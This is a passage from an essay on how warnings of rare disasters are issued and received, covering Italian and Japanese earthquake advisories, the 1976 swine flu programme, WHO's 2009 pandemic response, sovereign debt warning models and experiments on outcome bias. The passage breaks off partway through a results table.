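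An unusual sequence of earthquakes in 2016 was a hard test for the system. An earthquake of magnitude 6.0 struck Amatrice on 24 August and killed almost 300 people. Two more followed to the north on 26 October, and on 30 October one of magnitude 6.5 struck near Norcia, the strongest in Italy since 1980. The largest earthquake in a sequence typically comes first and smaller ones follow, but here the largest came more than two months after the start. Warner Marzocchi, who had helped to build the system, and two colleagues later found that its forecasts had matched the numbers and locations of the larger earthquakes well.

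That is good evidence that the models can follow a sequence once it is under way. They could give little warning of the Amatrice earthquake itself, because no obvious run of tremors came before it. The Norcia earthquake was the strongest, but it killed nobody directly, largely because the earlier earthquakes had already driven many people from their homes. They didn't need a forecast to know that their houses were unsafe. The system's figures went to the Civil Protection Department and not to the public, so the 2016 sequence provided no evidence of how ordinary people would use them.

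### Japan's first Nankai Trough advisory

Japan publishes warnings about the Nankai Trough, a plate boundary off its southern coast where an earthquake of magnitude 8 or 9 could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Under a system introduced in 2019, the Japan Meteorological Agency can announce that it is analysing unusual activity there, issue an advisory, or issue a full alert. It issues the full alert after an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more on the plate boundary. According to The Japan Times, Naoshi Hirata, who chairs the agency's expert committee on the trough, puts the chance of a second such earthquake at roughly 10%. Under a full alert, the government would ask some people to evacuate.

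The agency issued its first advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Miyazaki Prefecture. The advisory covered 707 municipalities in 29 of Japan's 47 prefectures. The government asked people to carry on with daily life but to check their evacuation routes, emergency supplies and any furniture that might fall over. The advisory ended on 15 August, after a week in which the agency saw no particular change at the plate boundary.

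The chance of a huge earthquake within that week was around 0.5%. The Japan Times gives 0.5% to 0.6%, while *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, by Ohtani and Hayashi, cites government guidelines that give about 0.4%. The official long-term estimate at the time was a 70% to 80% chance over 30 years, which is about 0.1% a week if the risk is constant. The advisory therefore announced a roughly fivefold rise, similar to the one in the running example.

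That ratio depends on a disputed baseline. Takeshi Sagiya, an earthquake researcher at Nagoya University, told The Japan Times that without some speculative models the 30-year figure could fall to 30% or lower. The weekly baseline would then be about 0.02%, and 0.5% would be more than a twentyfold increase. The evidence for the 0.5% would be the same with either baseline, because it comes mainly from how often earthquakes of about magnitude 7 have led to much larger ones. The relative risk is therefore less certain than the absolute risk here, while the opposite is usually true for epidemics.

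### What people did

Researchers at the University of Tokyo surveyed 9,400 people while the advisory was still in force. Jiji Press' *20 Pct Take No Action over Nankai Trough Quake Warning* (2024) reports that 83% of those in the affected prefectures had heard of it, but 21% took no particular action. About 20% checked their food and water, 9% agreed with their families on how to keep in touch, and 8% checked their furniture. Only 2% changed their travel plans. Naoya Sekiya, a professor at the centre that ran the survey, suspected that people paid more attention to being told they could carry on as normal than to the call for caution.

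Ohtani and Hayashi could compare answers from before and after. They had surveyed people about the advisory system in July 2023, a year before its first use, and they repeated the survey for Kansai University's research on 20–22 August 2024. Their analysis covers 2,800 people in seven prefectures each time. One question asked how likely a large earthquake was within a week of an advisory. The published counts work out as follows:

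| Believed chance of a large earthquake within a week | July 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 62% | 30% |
| About 10% or 25% | 27% | 33% |
| About 1% or less | 11% | 37% |

People's beliefs had moved towards the official figure, but 63% still chose 10% or more, which is at least about twenty times too high. Part of the improvement may not reflect a real change in belief. The second survey added 0.1% as an answer, which would have drawn some people towards the bottom of the scale. Ohtani and Hayashi also suspect hindsight bias, because people were recalling their beliefs after a week without a large earthquake.

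Ohtani and Hayashi contrast this with the University of Tokyo survey, in which three-quarters of people said during the advisory that they had expected an earthquake. Television and newspapers had already repeated that the chance was about one in several hundred. They therefore think the quiet week may have lowered people's estimates more than the explanations did. This is plausible, but only 30% of people had expected a large earthquake. The other 45% had expected one that wasn't large, which is reasonable in Japan.

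In the later survey, 27% of people had checked their stocks of food or fuel, 23% had checked their emergency bags, and 25% had done nothing. About 15% had bought extra food or fuel, the last-minute rush that the government had hoped to avoid. Only 5% had moved to a safer place in the house to sleep, although the government recommends it and it costs almost nothing. More than half had stopped feeling a heightened sense of danger within about three days.

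The share of people who kept drinking water for a disaster rose from 53% in 2023 to 65%, and the share with an emergency bag rose from 37% to 47%. Ohtani and Hayashi call the effect limited and say the deadly Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024 may explain some of the increase. They also found that people were less willing to take most precautions at the next advisory, whatever probability it gave. Still, 74% wanted the agency to keep issuing advisories, and most of that group wanted better explanation beforehand. Only 5% wanted the agency to stop.

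The evidence supports Jordan and colleagues on panic, but it gives much less support to their confidence that people can use a low probability. The public broadcaster NHK ran its own survey and brought journalists together to discuss how to cover the next advisory, as Yamamoto, Furusawa and Nakayama (2025) describe in *How the Media Should Prepare for Nankai Trough Earthquakes*.

### Was it worth the disruption?

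The government hadn't told anyone to cancel holidays or close beaches, but some people cancelled trips and some beaches closed. Railways cancelled or slowed trains, shops ran out of bottled water, and hotels lost bookings in the middle of the summer season, including in Kochi, which faces the trough. The mayor of Shirahama, a beach resort, went to petition the government. Even if only 2% of people change their plans, a few seaside towns can lose a lot of money.

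Manabu Hashimoto, a former director of Kyoto University's disaster prevention institute, thinks a probability of 0.5% doesn't justify such disruption. He also worries that people will become complacent if they receive these advisories regularly. He thinks people should always be as vigilant about a large earthquake as the advisory asks them to be.

A hypothetical example shows how strong his case is. Suppose the earthquake would kill 200,000 people, and precautions prompted by the advisory would save one in a hundred of them. If the chance of the earthquake during the week is 0.5%, the precautions would save ten lives on average. At €800,000 per life, the lower value that Marzocchi and Woo used for Vesuvius, those lives are worth €8 million. A week of empty hotels along a long coast could easily cost more.

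But a household that buys water for the advisory will probably still have it months later. By the official long-term estimate, the chance of a Nankai Trough earthquake is about 4.5% a year, nine times the chance during the advisory week. If the precautions lasted a year, they would save about 90 lives on average. With Sagiya's lower figure of 30% over 30 years, they would still save about 24.

This partly supports Hashimoto, since most of the benefit would come from being prepared all year. However, almost half of the people in the 2023 survey had no stored water, despite decades of advice to be ready at any time. The advisory seems to have given some of them a reason to buy it that week. A few precautions also make sense only for a short time. An elderly person who lives by the sea can stay with relatives inland for a week, but probably not for 30 years.

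Hirata defended the advisory as a nudge to check preparations, not a prediction, and compared it to drivers flashing their hazard lights when they see congestion ahead. Sagiya complained that the whole country seemed to be taking part in a social experiment. Ohtani and Hayashi suggest replacing the words "megathrust earthquake attention" in the advisory's name with something like "strengthen earthquake preparations", because the current words sound like a prediction. The new name would make the request clearer but hide the reason for it.

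### The Hokkaido and Sanriku advisories

A separate system, introduced in December 2022, covers the Pacific coast of northern Japan. In March 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off this coast two days before the magnitude 9 earthquake whose tsunami devastated it. When a strong enough earthquake strikes the area, the agency now issues an advisory that a much larger one may follow.

The first advisory followed an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 off Aomori Prefecture late on 8 December 2025. The Earthquake Research Committee's *Evaluation of Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8, 2025* (2025), from the government's expert panel, describes the chance of a mega-quake only as higher than usual. The second advisory followed an earthquake of magnitude 7.7 off the Sanriku coast on 20 April 2026. According to *Earthquake Advisory* (2026), on the news site Nippon.com, it covered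 182 municipalities, mainly along the coast from Hokkaido to Chiba, and meant that the chance of a large earthquake had risen from the usual 0.1% to 1%. The government asked residents to check their preparations, be ready to evacuate quickly, and always carry cash, identification and any necessary medicines.

| Advisory | Trigger | Chance of a much larger earthquake within a week | What followed |
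|---|---|---|---|
| Nankai Trough, August 2024 | Magnitude 7.1 | About 0.5% | No mega-quake |
| Hokkaido and Sanriku, December 2025 | Magnitude 7.5 | About 1% | Magnitude 6.9, no mega-quake |
| Hokkaido and Sanriku, April 2026 | Magnitude 7.7 | About 1% | No mega-quake |

The magnitude 6.9 earthquake came four days into the December advisory and, as Virgin Radio Dubai reported, led the agency to issue a brief tsunami advisory. The earthquake doesn't count as a hit because the December advisory warned of one of magnitude 8 or more, which would release over 40 times as much energy.

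All three advisories were false alarms in this sense, but if the stated probabilities were right, there was a 97.5% chance of this happening. The northern system produced two advisories in its first three and a half years. At that rate, with a 1% chance each time, a mega-quake would follow an advisory about once every 175 years.

### Triggers, expiry dates and the Kumamoto earthquake

The agency could justify each advisory by pointing to a rule adopted years earlier, as could the astronomers who warned about asteroid 2024 YR4. When an advisory ends after a week, hotels and families also know when they can go back to normal.

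The risk is still above normal on that date. Suppose the extra risk falls in inverse proportion to the time since the first earthquake, and the advisory starts two hours after it. If the total risk in the first week is 1%, compared with the usual 0.1%, it will still be about 0.24% in the second week. A one-week limit is a compromise between the remaining risk and how long people will put up with precautions, and officials have to say so if they don't want the expiry to sound like an all-clear.

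A trigger also produces odd results near its threshold. On 25 June 2026, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off Iwate Prefecture shook parts of Aomori harder than the April earthquake had, and injured six people. Tuoi Tre News' *Powerful quake hits northeastern Japan; 6 injured* (2026) reports that an agency official said there would be no advisory because the earthquake had not met the criteria. He still asked people to be careful for about a week.

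Earthquake Research Committee's *Evaluation of Earthquake Offshore of Iwate Prefecture on June 25, 2026* (2026) gives the reason for that advice, a 10% to 20% chance of another earthquake of similar size. Someone in a weak building had more reason to worry about this than about a 1% chance of a mega-quake. But the special advisory has a name and a map, and attracts far more attention than the routine request for caution. (The largest earthquakes over the next two weeks were two of magnitude 6.1, according to a later evaluation by the Earthquake Research Committee.)

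On 8 November 2026, a strong earthquake in Aichi Prefecture, near the Nankai Trough, injured 24 people. The agency's panel found no sign that a mega-quake had become more likely. News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time* quotes Hirata as saying that the earthquake "will not lead to a Nankai Trough megaquake". That prediction is stronger than the panel's finding could support. But unlike De Bernardinis, Hirata immediately added that a mega-quake could still happen and that people should prepare for one.

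The deadliest of these recent earthquakes, a magnitude 7.1 in Kumamoto Prefecture in southwestern Japan on 28 July 2026, had no apparent connection with any advisory. By 9 August the authorities had counted 39 deaths and 699 destroyed homes, according to the engineering consultancy EJEC's *2026年7月28日「令和8年熊本地震」(MJ7.1)の地震動* (2026). The northern advisory had expired three months earlier and concerned a coast more than 1,000 km away. Both advisory systems are for huge earthquakes at offshore plate boundaries, whereas this one happened on land, about 15 km down in the Earth's crust. Jiji Press' *Kumamoto Quake Tied to Fault Zone behind 2016 Temblors* (2026) traces it to the Hinagu fault zone, which also produced a major earthquake in 2016.

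Hashimoto had warned of a similar problem, recalling that before the Kobe earthquake of 1995 the government had concentrated on the Tokai region further east, and people around Kobe had come to think they were safe. The recent advisories did not help people in Kumamoto, though nobody has shown that the advisories misled them in the same way.

The Earthquake Research Committee (2026) had already rated one section of the fault zone as high risk and put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more somewhere in southern Kyushu at 7% to 18% over 30 years. Spread evenly, that is between about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 8,000 in any given week, far too low for a weekly advisory. For a risk that stays at that level until an earthquake happens, the useful precautions are building codes and the strengthening of older houses, the slow measures that the international commission ranked first.

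## Pandemic and sovereign debt warnings that change the outcome

Warnings about epidemics and government defaults can change whether the event happens, unlike an earthquake advisory, which can affect how many people die but not whether the fault slips. A heeded warning about an epidemic can prevent it and so look mistaken, as the ozone warnings did to one critic. If lenders act on a warning that a government may default, they will charge that government more to borrow, which makes a default more likely and will make the warning look correct.

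Suppose the evaluator in the running example publishes a risk of 1.5%, and the precautions that follow cut it to 0.5%. Both figures can be right, because the first is the risk if nobody acts and the second is the risk if people do. Each is a *conditional forecast*, the probability of one event assuming that another happens. Publishing both makes it harder to mistake a successful warning for a bad estimate.

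### Swine flu in 1976

But the absence of a disaster doesn't always mean that the warning prevented it. The best-documented case is the American swine flu programme of 1976. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed it from files and interviews for the health secretary who inherited the programme.

In early 1976 an unfamiliar influenza virus infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It killed one, made at least twelve others ill and may have infected as many as 500. It resembled the virus experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no specific immunity to it. But by March nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else.

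The government's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of an epidemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but they regarded these figures as personal judgement and didn't argue about them in the meeting. The message then changed as it moved up the government:

| Date | Source | Description of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Committee members, privately | Mostly 2% to 20% |
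| 10 March | Committee members, in the meeting | A possibility |
| 13 March | David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) | A "strong possibility" |
| 15 March | A senior health official, asked for the probability | "Unknown" |
| 15 March | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | An epidemic "will" come and kill a million Americans |
| 24 March | President Gerald Ford, in public | A "very real possibility" |

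Mathews had also merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a 2% chance of each makes very long odds for both together. Multiplying the two gives 0.04%, and even 20% for each gives only 4%.

The word "unknown" made the warning stronger, although it sounds more cautious than a number. Mathews took it to mean a probability above zero, and he thought that was enough to force the government to act. He couldn't imagine telling voters after a pandemic that the chance had been only 2% or 5%.

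The word also made the warning impossible to update. In July, Ford asked whether anything had changed. Theodore Cooper, the government's most senior health official under Mathews, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. By then most specialists sensed the odds were falling every week. An adviser who had said 10% in March would have had to give Ford a lower figure in July.

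### Forty million vaccinations and no epidemic

Congress paid for enough vaccine for everyone, and vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three people over 70 died soon after injections at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended the programme. A CDC official then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. At that rate, about 11 of every 100,000 people vaccinated at that age would die within a day by coincidence. Neustadt and Fineberg think the CDC should have told the states and the press to expect such deaths before the programme started.

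The epidemic never came, and a real side effect ended the programme. The government stopped vaccinating on 16 December after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. The early data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times as likely, though the absolute risk was about 1 in 105,000, with a 1 in 2 million risk of death. More than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, so those rates imply about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

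The new administration replaced Sencer in February 1977. Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse the CDC of crying wolf whenever it proposed new preventive measures, possibly for years.

The vaccine can't be the reason there was no epidemic, because the virus had apparently stopped spreading months before the first injection. But one season without an epidemic is weak evidence against the experts' private estimates, since it is only 1.1 times as likely if the risk was 1% as if it was 10%.

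### Making the vaccine and giving it

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize Sencer for combining two decisions that had different deadlines. Manufacturers had to start almost at once, because they grew the vaccine in eggs and were about to lose their egg supply. Nobody had to decide in March whether to inject it, and waiting would have let the government throw away vaccine it didn't need instead of giving injections it couldn't take back.

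One committee member, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but the committee never answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile because immunity took two weeks to develop, and air travel could carry the virus across the country before then. Officials also feared being blamed if people died while the vaccine sat in refrigerators.

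How much waiting would have cost depends on the probability that nobody discussed. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. Suppose that vaccinating early would have avoided half of that. Sencer's budget was $100 million for the vaccine and $34 million for everything else. If the government had made the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak, it would have saved most of the $34 million whenever no outbreak came, but lost some protection whenever one did:

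| Chance of an epidemic | Average saving from waiting | Average value of early vaccination | Waiting pays if the delay loses less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $33 million | $60 million | 56% of the protection |
| 10% | $31 million | $300 million | 10% |
| 20% | $27 million | $600 million | 4.5% |

At 20%, Sencer's hurry looks reasonable. At 2%, waiting is much better than vaccinating early, and even making the vaccine costs more than it saves on average. The committee's private estimates therefore ranged from a case for doing very little to a case for vaccinating everyone. (The table leaves out side effects, which strengthen the case for waiting.)

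Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have set a trigger for mass vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. Leading sceptics told them that if swine flu had reappeared, they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months, given the supplies. More generally, Neustadt and Fineberg want officials to write down at the start which evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead. Ford could then have checked in July whether any of that evidence had appeared.

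Thirty years later, Sencer and his CDC colleague Millar defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake, but accept that the decision to start vaccinating on the basis of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate. They also recall that the CDC had deliberately played down the link to the 1918 pandemic, although Sencer's memo listed it second among its facts.

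### The World Health Organization after 2009

In June 2009, WHO declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 influenza. The virus spread around the world, so the declaration was accurate by WHO's official definition, which depended only on spread. But most cases were mild, and many governments had bought vaccine expecting a more severe pandemic.

A year later the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) condemned the response in *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), which accused WHO of having "vastly overestimated" the pandemic's seriousness, and health authorities of wasting public money and frightening people without cause. The vote was 60 to 1, according to IP-Watch's *WHO flu misconduct debate polarising as independent review advances* (2010). Paul Flynn, the British politician who led the inquiry, said WHO's expert advisers "got it wrong", PACE (2010) reported.

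Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the swine flu study, chaired WHO's own review. In its report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the committee insists that critics should use only what people knew at the time. Of 899 hospital patients in Mexico that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. The severity stayed very uncertain until well after governments had to order vaccine. As late as August, US presidential advisers described a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States, and the midpoint of that range was about five times the later estimate.

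That is a better answer to Flynn's remark than to the rest of PACE's complaint. PACE also objected that WHO had been slow to revise its position as evidence of a milder pandemic came in, and had kept its advisers' names and interests secret. These criticisms would be fair even if the pandemic had been severe.

The committee agreed with some of the criticism. It found no evidence of wrongdoing or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions, but found that secrecy about the advisers had fed suspicion. It also criticised WHO for having no usable measure of severity. One WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO changed such pages to match its official definition without explanation, and people suspected it of quietly making a pandemic easier to declare.

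The death toll was also higher than it first appeared. Critics judged the warning in 2010, before anyone had measured the toll properly. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but in 2012 a team led by Fatimah Dawood of the CDC estimated that about 284,000 people had died in the first year.

### How agencies describe H5N1

Health agencies now separate the questions that people confused in 1976 and 2009. The CDC scores new animal influenza viruses from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to start spreading easily between people and, separately, on how much harm they would do if they did. In 2024 it scored an H5N1 bird flu virus from a Texas dairy worker at about 5.8 for likelihood and 6.1 for harm, and called both "moderate".

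The CDC also called the current risk to the general public "low". In 2025, WHO and the international agencies for food and animal health rated the global risk to public health "low", and "low to moderate" for people exposed through their work. A "low" risk today is consistent with the virus having a "moderate" potential to cause a pandemic, but a reader who sees only one of the two ratings could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

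In 2024 the CDC also listed evidence that would raise its assessment, such as person-to-person spread or genetic changes that make it easier. This is close to what Neustadt and Fineberg wanted. But neither the words nor the scores are probabilities, so a health ministry can't compare them with a cost-loss ratio. The Torino levels for asteroids have the same drawback.

### How a debt-crisis model decides to warn

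Economists have more past events to work with, because governments default or need rescuing fairly often. To build an early-warning model, they first define the crisis it should predict, such as a default or an emergency loan within the next two years. They collect *indicators* that tend to look different before a crisis, such as public debt, foreign currency reserves and the trade balance. A statistical model weights these indicators to estimate each country's probability of a crisis. Finally, the economists choose the probability above which the model gives a warning.

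To choose the threshold, they need to decide how bad a missed crisis is compared with a false alarm. A common *loss function*, a formula for the total cost of mistakes, is:

loss = θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 – θ) × (share of calm years with a false alarm)

The weight θ is between 0 and 1, and a higher θ puts more weight on missed crises. Suppose economists test a model on 1,000 past country-years, of which 40 came before a crisis and 960 did not. These invented results show what happens at three thresholds:

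| Threshold | Crises missed | False alarms | Loss if θ = 0.2 | Loss if θ = 0.5 | Loss if θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4 (10%) | 336 (35%) | 0.30 | 0.23 | **0.15** |
| 8% | 12 (30%) | 96 (10%) | 0.14 | **0.20** | 0.26 |
| 20% | 24 (60%) | 12 (1.25%) | **0.13** | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Bold marks the lowest loss in each column. With the same model and data, the best threshold falls from 20% to 3% as missed crises get more weight.

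Even with θ at 0.5, which looks neutral, missing one crisis adds as much to the loss as 24 false alarms, because there are 24 calm years for every crisis year. With θ at 0.8, it adds as much as 96. An economist who thinks in terms of the cost-loss rule should work out this ratio before choosing θ.

The false-alarm rate is also easy to misread. At the 8% threshold, the model gives a false alarm in only 10% of calm years, but 96 of its 124 warnings (77%) are false alarms. A finance minister told that the model has "a 10% false-alarm rate" may think that nine in ten warnings come true.

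### The International Monetary Fund's two thresholds

Since 2022, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in trouble, has used its current debt framework for countries that borrow from financial markets. The framework's statistical tools have two thresholds. The IMF sets the lower one so that about 10% of past crises fall below it, and the upper one so that about 10% of cases without a crisis fall above it. Countries below both are rated low risk, countries above both are rated high risk, and the rest are rated moderate risk.

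In the invented example, the thresholds would be 3% and 8%:

| Rating | Country-years | Crises | Share followed by a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 628 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 248 | 8 | 3% |
| High | 124 | 28 | 23% |

This is more informative than a yes-or-no warning. The middle group contains a fifth of the crises, and with a single threshold every country in that group would count as either safe or dangerous. But even a country rated "high" has a 77% chance of no crisis.

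The 10% error rates come from the past cases that the IMF used to set the thresholds, so they are a best case for the tools' performance. New crises may have different causes, and models usually do worse on data their designers haven't seen. IMF staff can also overrule the model if they know something it leaves out. Alongside the medium-term results, country reports give the estimated chances of a missed crisis and a false alarm, which most warnings don't include.

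The IMF publishes its medium-term ratings, but if a country isn't drawing on an IMF loan, the IMF keeps its ratings for the next year or two private. Lenders would be most likely to act on these near-term warnings.

The IMF also keeps most of its warnings about unlikely disasters confidential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies asked the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to run a regular Early Warning Exercise. Twice a year, the two bodies privately brief finance ministers and central bank governors on improbable shocks that would do great damage. They have published their methods but not most of the warnings. Officials can speak more frankly in private, and a public warning about a named country or bank could start the panic it describes. But the secrecy means outsiders can't tell whether the warnings were good or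 whether anyone acted on them.

### How a warning could cause a default

Suppose lenders want to earn 3% a year on average, and expect to recover half of what a government owes them if it defaults. They will charge about 4% interest if they think the yearly chance of default is 2%, and about 8.4% if they think it is 10%. Take a government that owes as much as its country produces in a year and replaces a fifth of its debt with new loans each year. The higher rate costs it an extra 0.9% of national income in the first year, and 4.4% a year once it has replaced all the debt. That could make a manageable debt unmanageable, though a government with long-term loans has several years to respond.

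A forecaster whom lenders trust therefore has to allow for the effect of the forecast. Suppose a government has a 3% chance of default if nobody publishes a warning, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds 0.4 points to that risk. Publishing a forecast of 3% raises the risk to 4.2%, so the forecast is too low. Only a forecast of 5% matches the resulting risk, because 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.

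The published 5% default risk is accurate, but publishing it caused two of the five percentage points. A forecaster who had made up the 5% would be just as accurate, and would look perceptive if a default followed. If each published percentage point raised the risk by at least one point, no forecast below 100% could be accurate.

### Three American downgrades

Rating agencies regularly publish warnings like this. They grade governments on how likely the governments are to repay their debt, and for decades the three largest agencies gave the United States their top grade. Standard & Poor's lowered its grade by one step in August 2011, Fitch did so in August 2023 and Moody's in May 2025. The United States did not default after any of these downgrades.

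In all three downgrades, the agency was claiming that a very small risk had become slightly larger, since the second-highest grade still means that it considers default very unlikely. The years without a default can't show whether Standard & Poor's was right to act in 2011 or Moody's was right to wait almost 14 years longer, just as years without an epidemic can't show whether a warning about one was right.

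The downgrades didn't send borrowing costs spiralling either. On the first trading day after the 2011 downgrade, American share prices fell by almost 7%, but the interest rate on ten-year government bonds also fell, from about 2.6% to 2.4%, because frightened investors bought the bonds that Standard & Poor's had just downgraded. After the 2023 downgrade, the rate rose by less than 0.2 percentage points over two days, in a week when the Treasury also announced plans to borrow more. It hardly moved on the first trading day after the 2025 downgrade.

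The United States is a poor guide to other countries, though, because it borrows in a currency it issues and investors buy its bonds for safety in a crisis. A small country that owes dollars and must repay them next year has neither advantage.

### Do ratings make crises worse?

In *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies* (1999), Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz argued that downgrading a country's debt can worsen a financial crisis. They found that rating agencies had failed to foresee the East Asian crisis of 1997 and had then cut the affected countries' ratings by more than the economic data justified. This would have made borrowing more expensive when those countries most needed money. Nada Mora re-examined the evidence in *Sovereign credit ratings: guilty beyond reasonable doubt?* (2006) and disagreed. Mora argued that ratings were slow to change in both directions, so the agencies looked harsh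 during the crisis mainly because they had been too generous before it.

The effect of a downgrade is hard to isolate because downgrades and high interest rates often have the same cause. Greece revealed in late 2009 that its deficit was much larger than it had reported, and lenders were already demanding far higher interest before Standard & Poor's cut the country's rating to "junk" in April 2010. Greece imposed large losses on its lenders in 2012, but nobody can know whether it would have done so without the downgrade.

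*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (2017), by Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, separates the effect of a downgrade from the effect of a company's own problems. Agencies rarely rate a company above its own government, so when they downgrade the government, they often downgrade the country's strongest companies too, even if nothing has changed at those companies. The paper compares companies at this limit with similar ones rated just below it, and finds that those at the limit cut their investment by more.

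This is good evidence that a rating can itself do harm. But it concerns company investment, and a country can lose some investment without defaulting. A warning could plausibly push a government that must borrow soon into default, though the evidence for this is much weaker than the confidentiality of the IMF's warnings might suggest.

### Public or private warnings

The case for a public warning is strongest when many people can reduce the risk. In an epidemic, a public warning can prompt millions of people to get vaccinated or stay at home when they are ill. With government debt, the people who can reduce the risk are mostly a few ministers and officials, while lenders who hear a public warning can protect themselves in ways that increase the risk.

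News of an outbreak can also make the wider damage worse, because other countries may close their borders. International rules require governments to justify restrictions stricter than WHO recommends, but the WHO review found no consequences for those that don't. A government that expects to lose its tourists and exports therefore has a reason to report an outbreak late. A public debt warning can also do good if it persuades voters to accept a smaller deficit while there is still time.

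Private warnings have their own dangers. Ministers can ignore them without anyone knowing, and people with access can profit from them. They may also leak, and lenders who discover a secret warning may assume the truth is even worse.

A fixed timetable avoids some of this. Since 2013, European Union rules have required agencies to announce in advance when they will publish ratings of European governments, and normally to publish them on a Friday after markets close. Investors then learn nothing from the timing and have a weekend to read the reasons. Someone issuing a warning could similarly tell the government privately first, and agree on a date when the warning will be published regardless of what the government does.

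The evaluator in the running example faces both problems. Health ministries and sellers of synthetic DNA need to know that the risk has risen, but publishing which laboratory problems the AI system solves could help someone start a pandemic. The evaluator can publish the probabilities and recommended precautions, and give the technical details only to people who need them to reduce the risk.

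## How people judge the warner when nothing happens

The American government replaced David Sencer about two months after it stopped vaccinating people against swine flu. The epidemic he had warned about never came, but that alone doesn't show he was wrong to warn, because he had to decide in March 1976 based on what he knew then. *Outcome bias* means judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. It particularly affects people who warn of rare catastrophes, because the outcome will nearly always make them look wrong.

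### The experiments on outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from –3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to go ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 if the operation succeeded and –0.05 if the man died, although they knew the odds in both versions. Across all the matched cases, the gap averaged 0.7 points. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but all seven had shown the bias in their ratings.

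The doctor might have known something the students didn't, so Baron and Hershey had 40 people rate bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from –30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and –6.5 if he lost. The result of the option he turned down also affected the ratings, and his decision to take the $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A government that buys vaccine before a quiet year is in a similar position, because everyone can see afterwards that it would have been better off keeping the money.

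*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The gap was larger than in the original study, perhaps because the students there had seen both endings and some had repeated their first answer.

Only 44 people in the replication said that the outcome shouldn't count, and even they rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death. Most of the others thought it should count, unlike the students in 1988. A warner can't expect to win people over just by pointing out that they are judging by the outcome, since many see nothing wrong with that.

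Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* found a gap of 0.73 standard deviations among 409 people. The replication's gap was similar for decisions made by the patient (0.77) and larger for decisions made by the doctor (1.10). However, *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce the related finding that chance outcomes affect how ethical a decision seems.

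Outcome bias can also lead to people losing their jobs. In *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, Ferguson (2025) compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Whether a team narrowly wins or loses is largely luck, but coaches cut their ratings sharply after narrow losses, and player turnover tripled.

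### Would you sign the warning?

Caviola, Coleman, Winter and Lewis tested whether people expect this treatment and keep quiet to avoid it. Their *Crying wolf* (2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants.

In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. Without a vaccine, the virus would kill millions. The experts could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Even if the virus killed only one million people, the vaccine would cost $200,000 per expected life saved, so the warning was easy to justify.

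Half the participants would have to warn under their own names, and half could warn anonymously. On a scale from 1 to 7, the named group rated their likelihood of warning at 4.56 on average, and the anonymous group at 5.25. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. Fear of blame therefore made people less willing to warn, but those who had to give their names were still slightly more inclined to warn than not.

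Three more studies compared an unlikely disaster with a likely but smaller one. In the first, 539 Americans imagined warning about a storm. For some, the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and for others, a 99% chance of killing one million. Everyone could pay a quarter of their monthly income to stay anonymous. In the second, 498 elected local policymakers in the United States imagined writing a newspaper article about a 1% chance of losing $100 million in revenue or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. In the third, 500 AI researchers considered two risks from AI that were equally important to prepare for, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate.

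| Average rating | Unlikely, severe risk | Likely, smaller risk |
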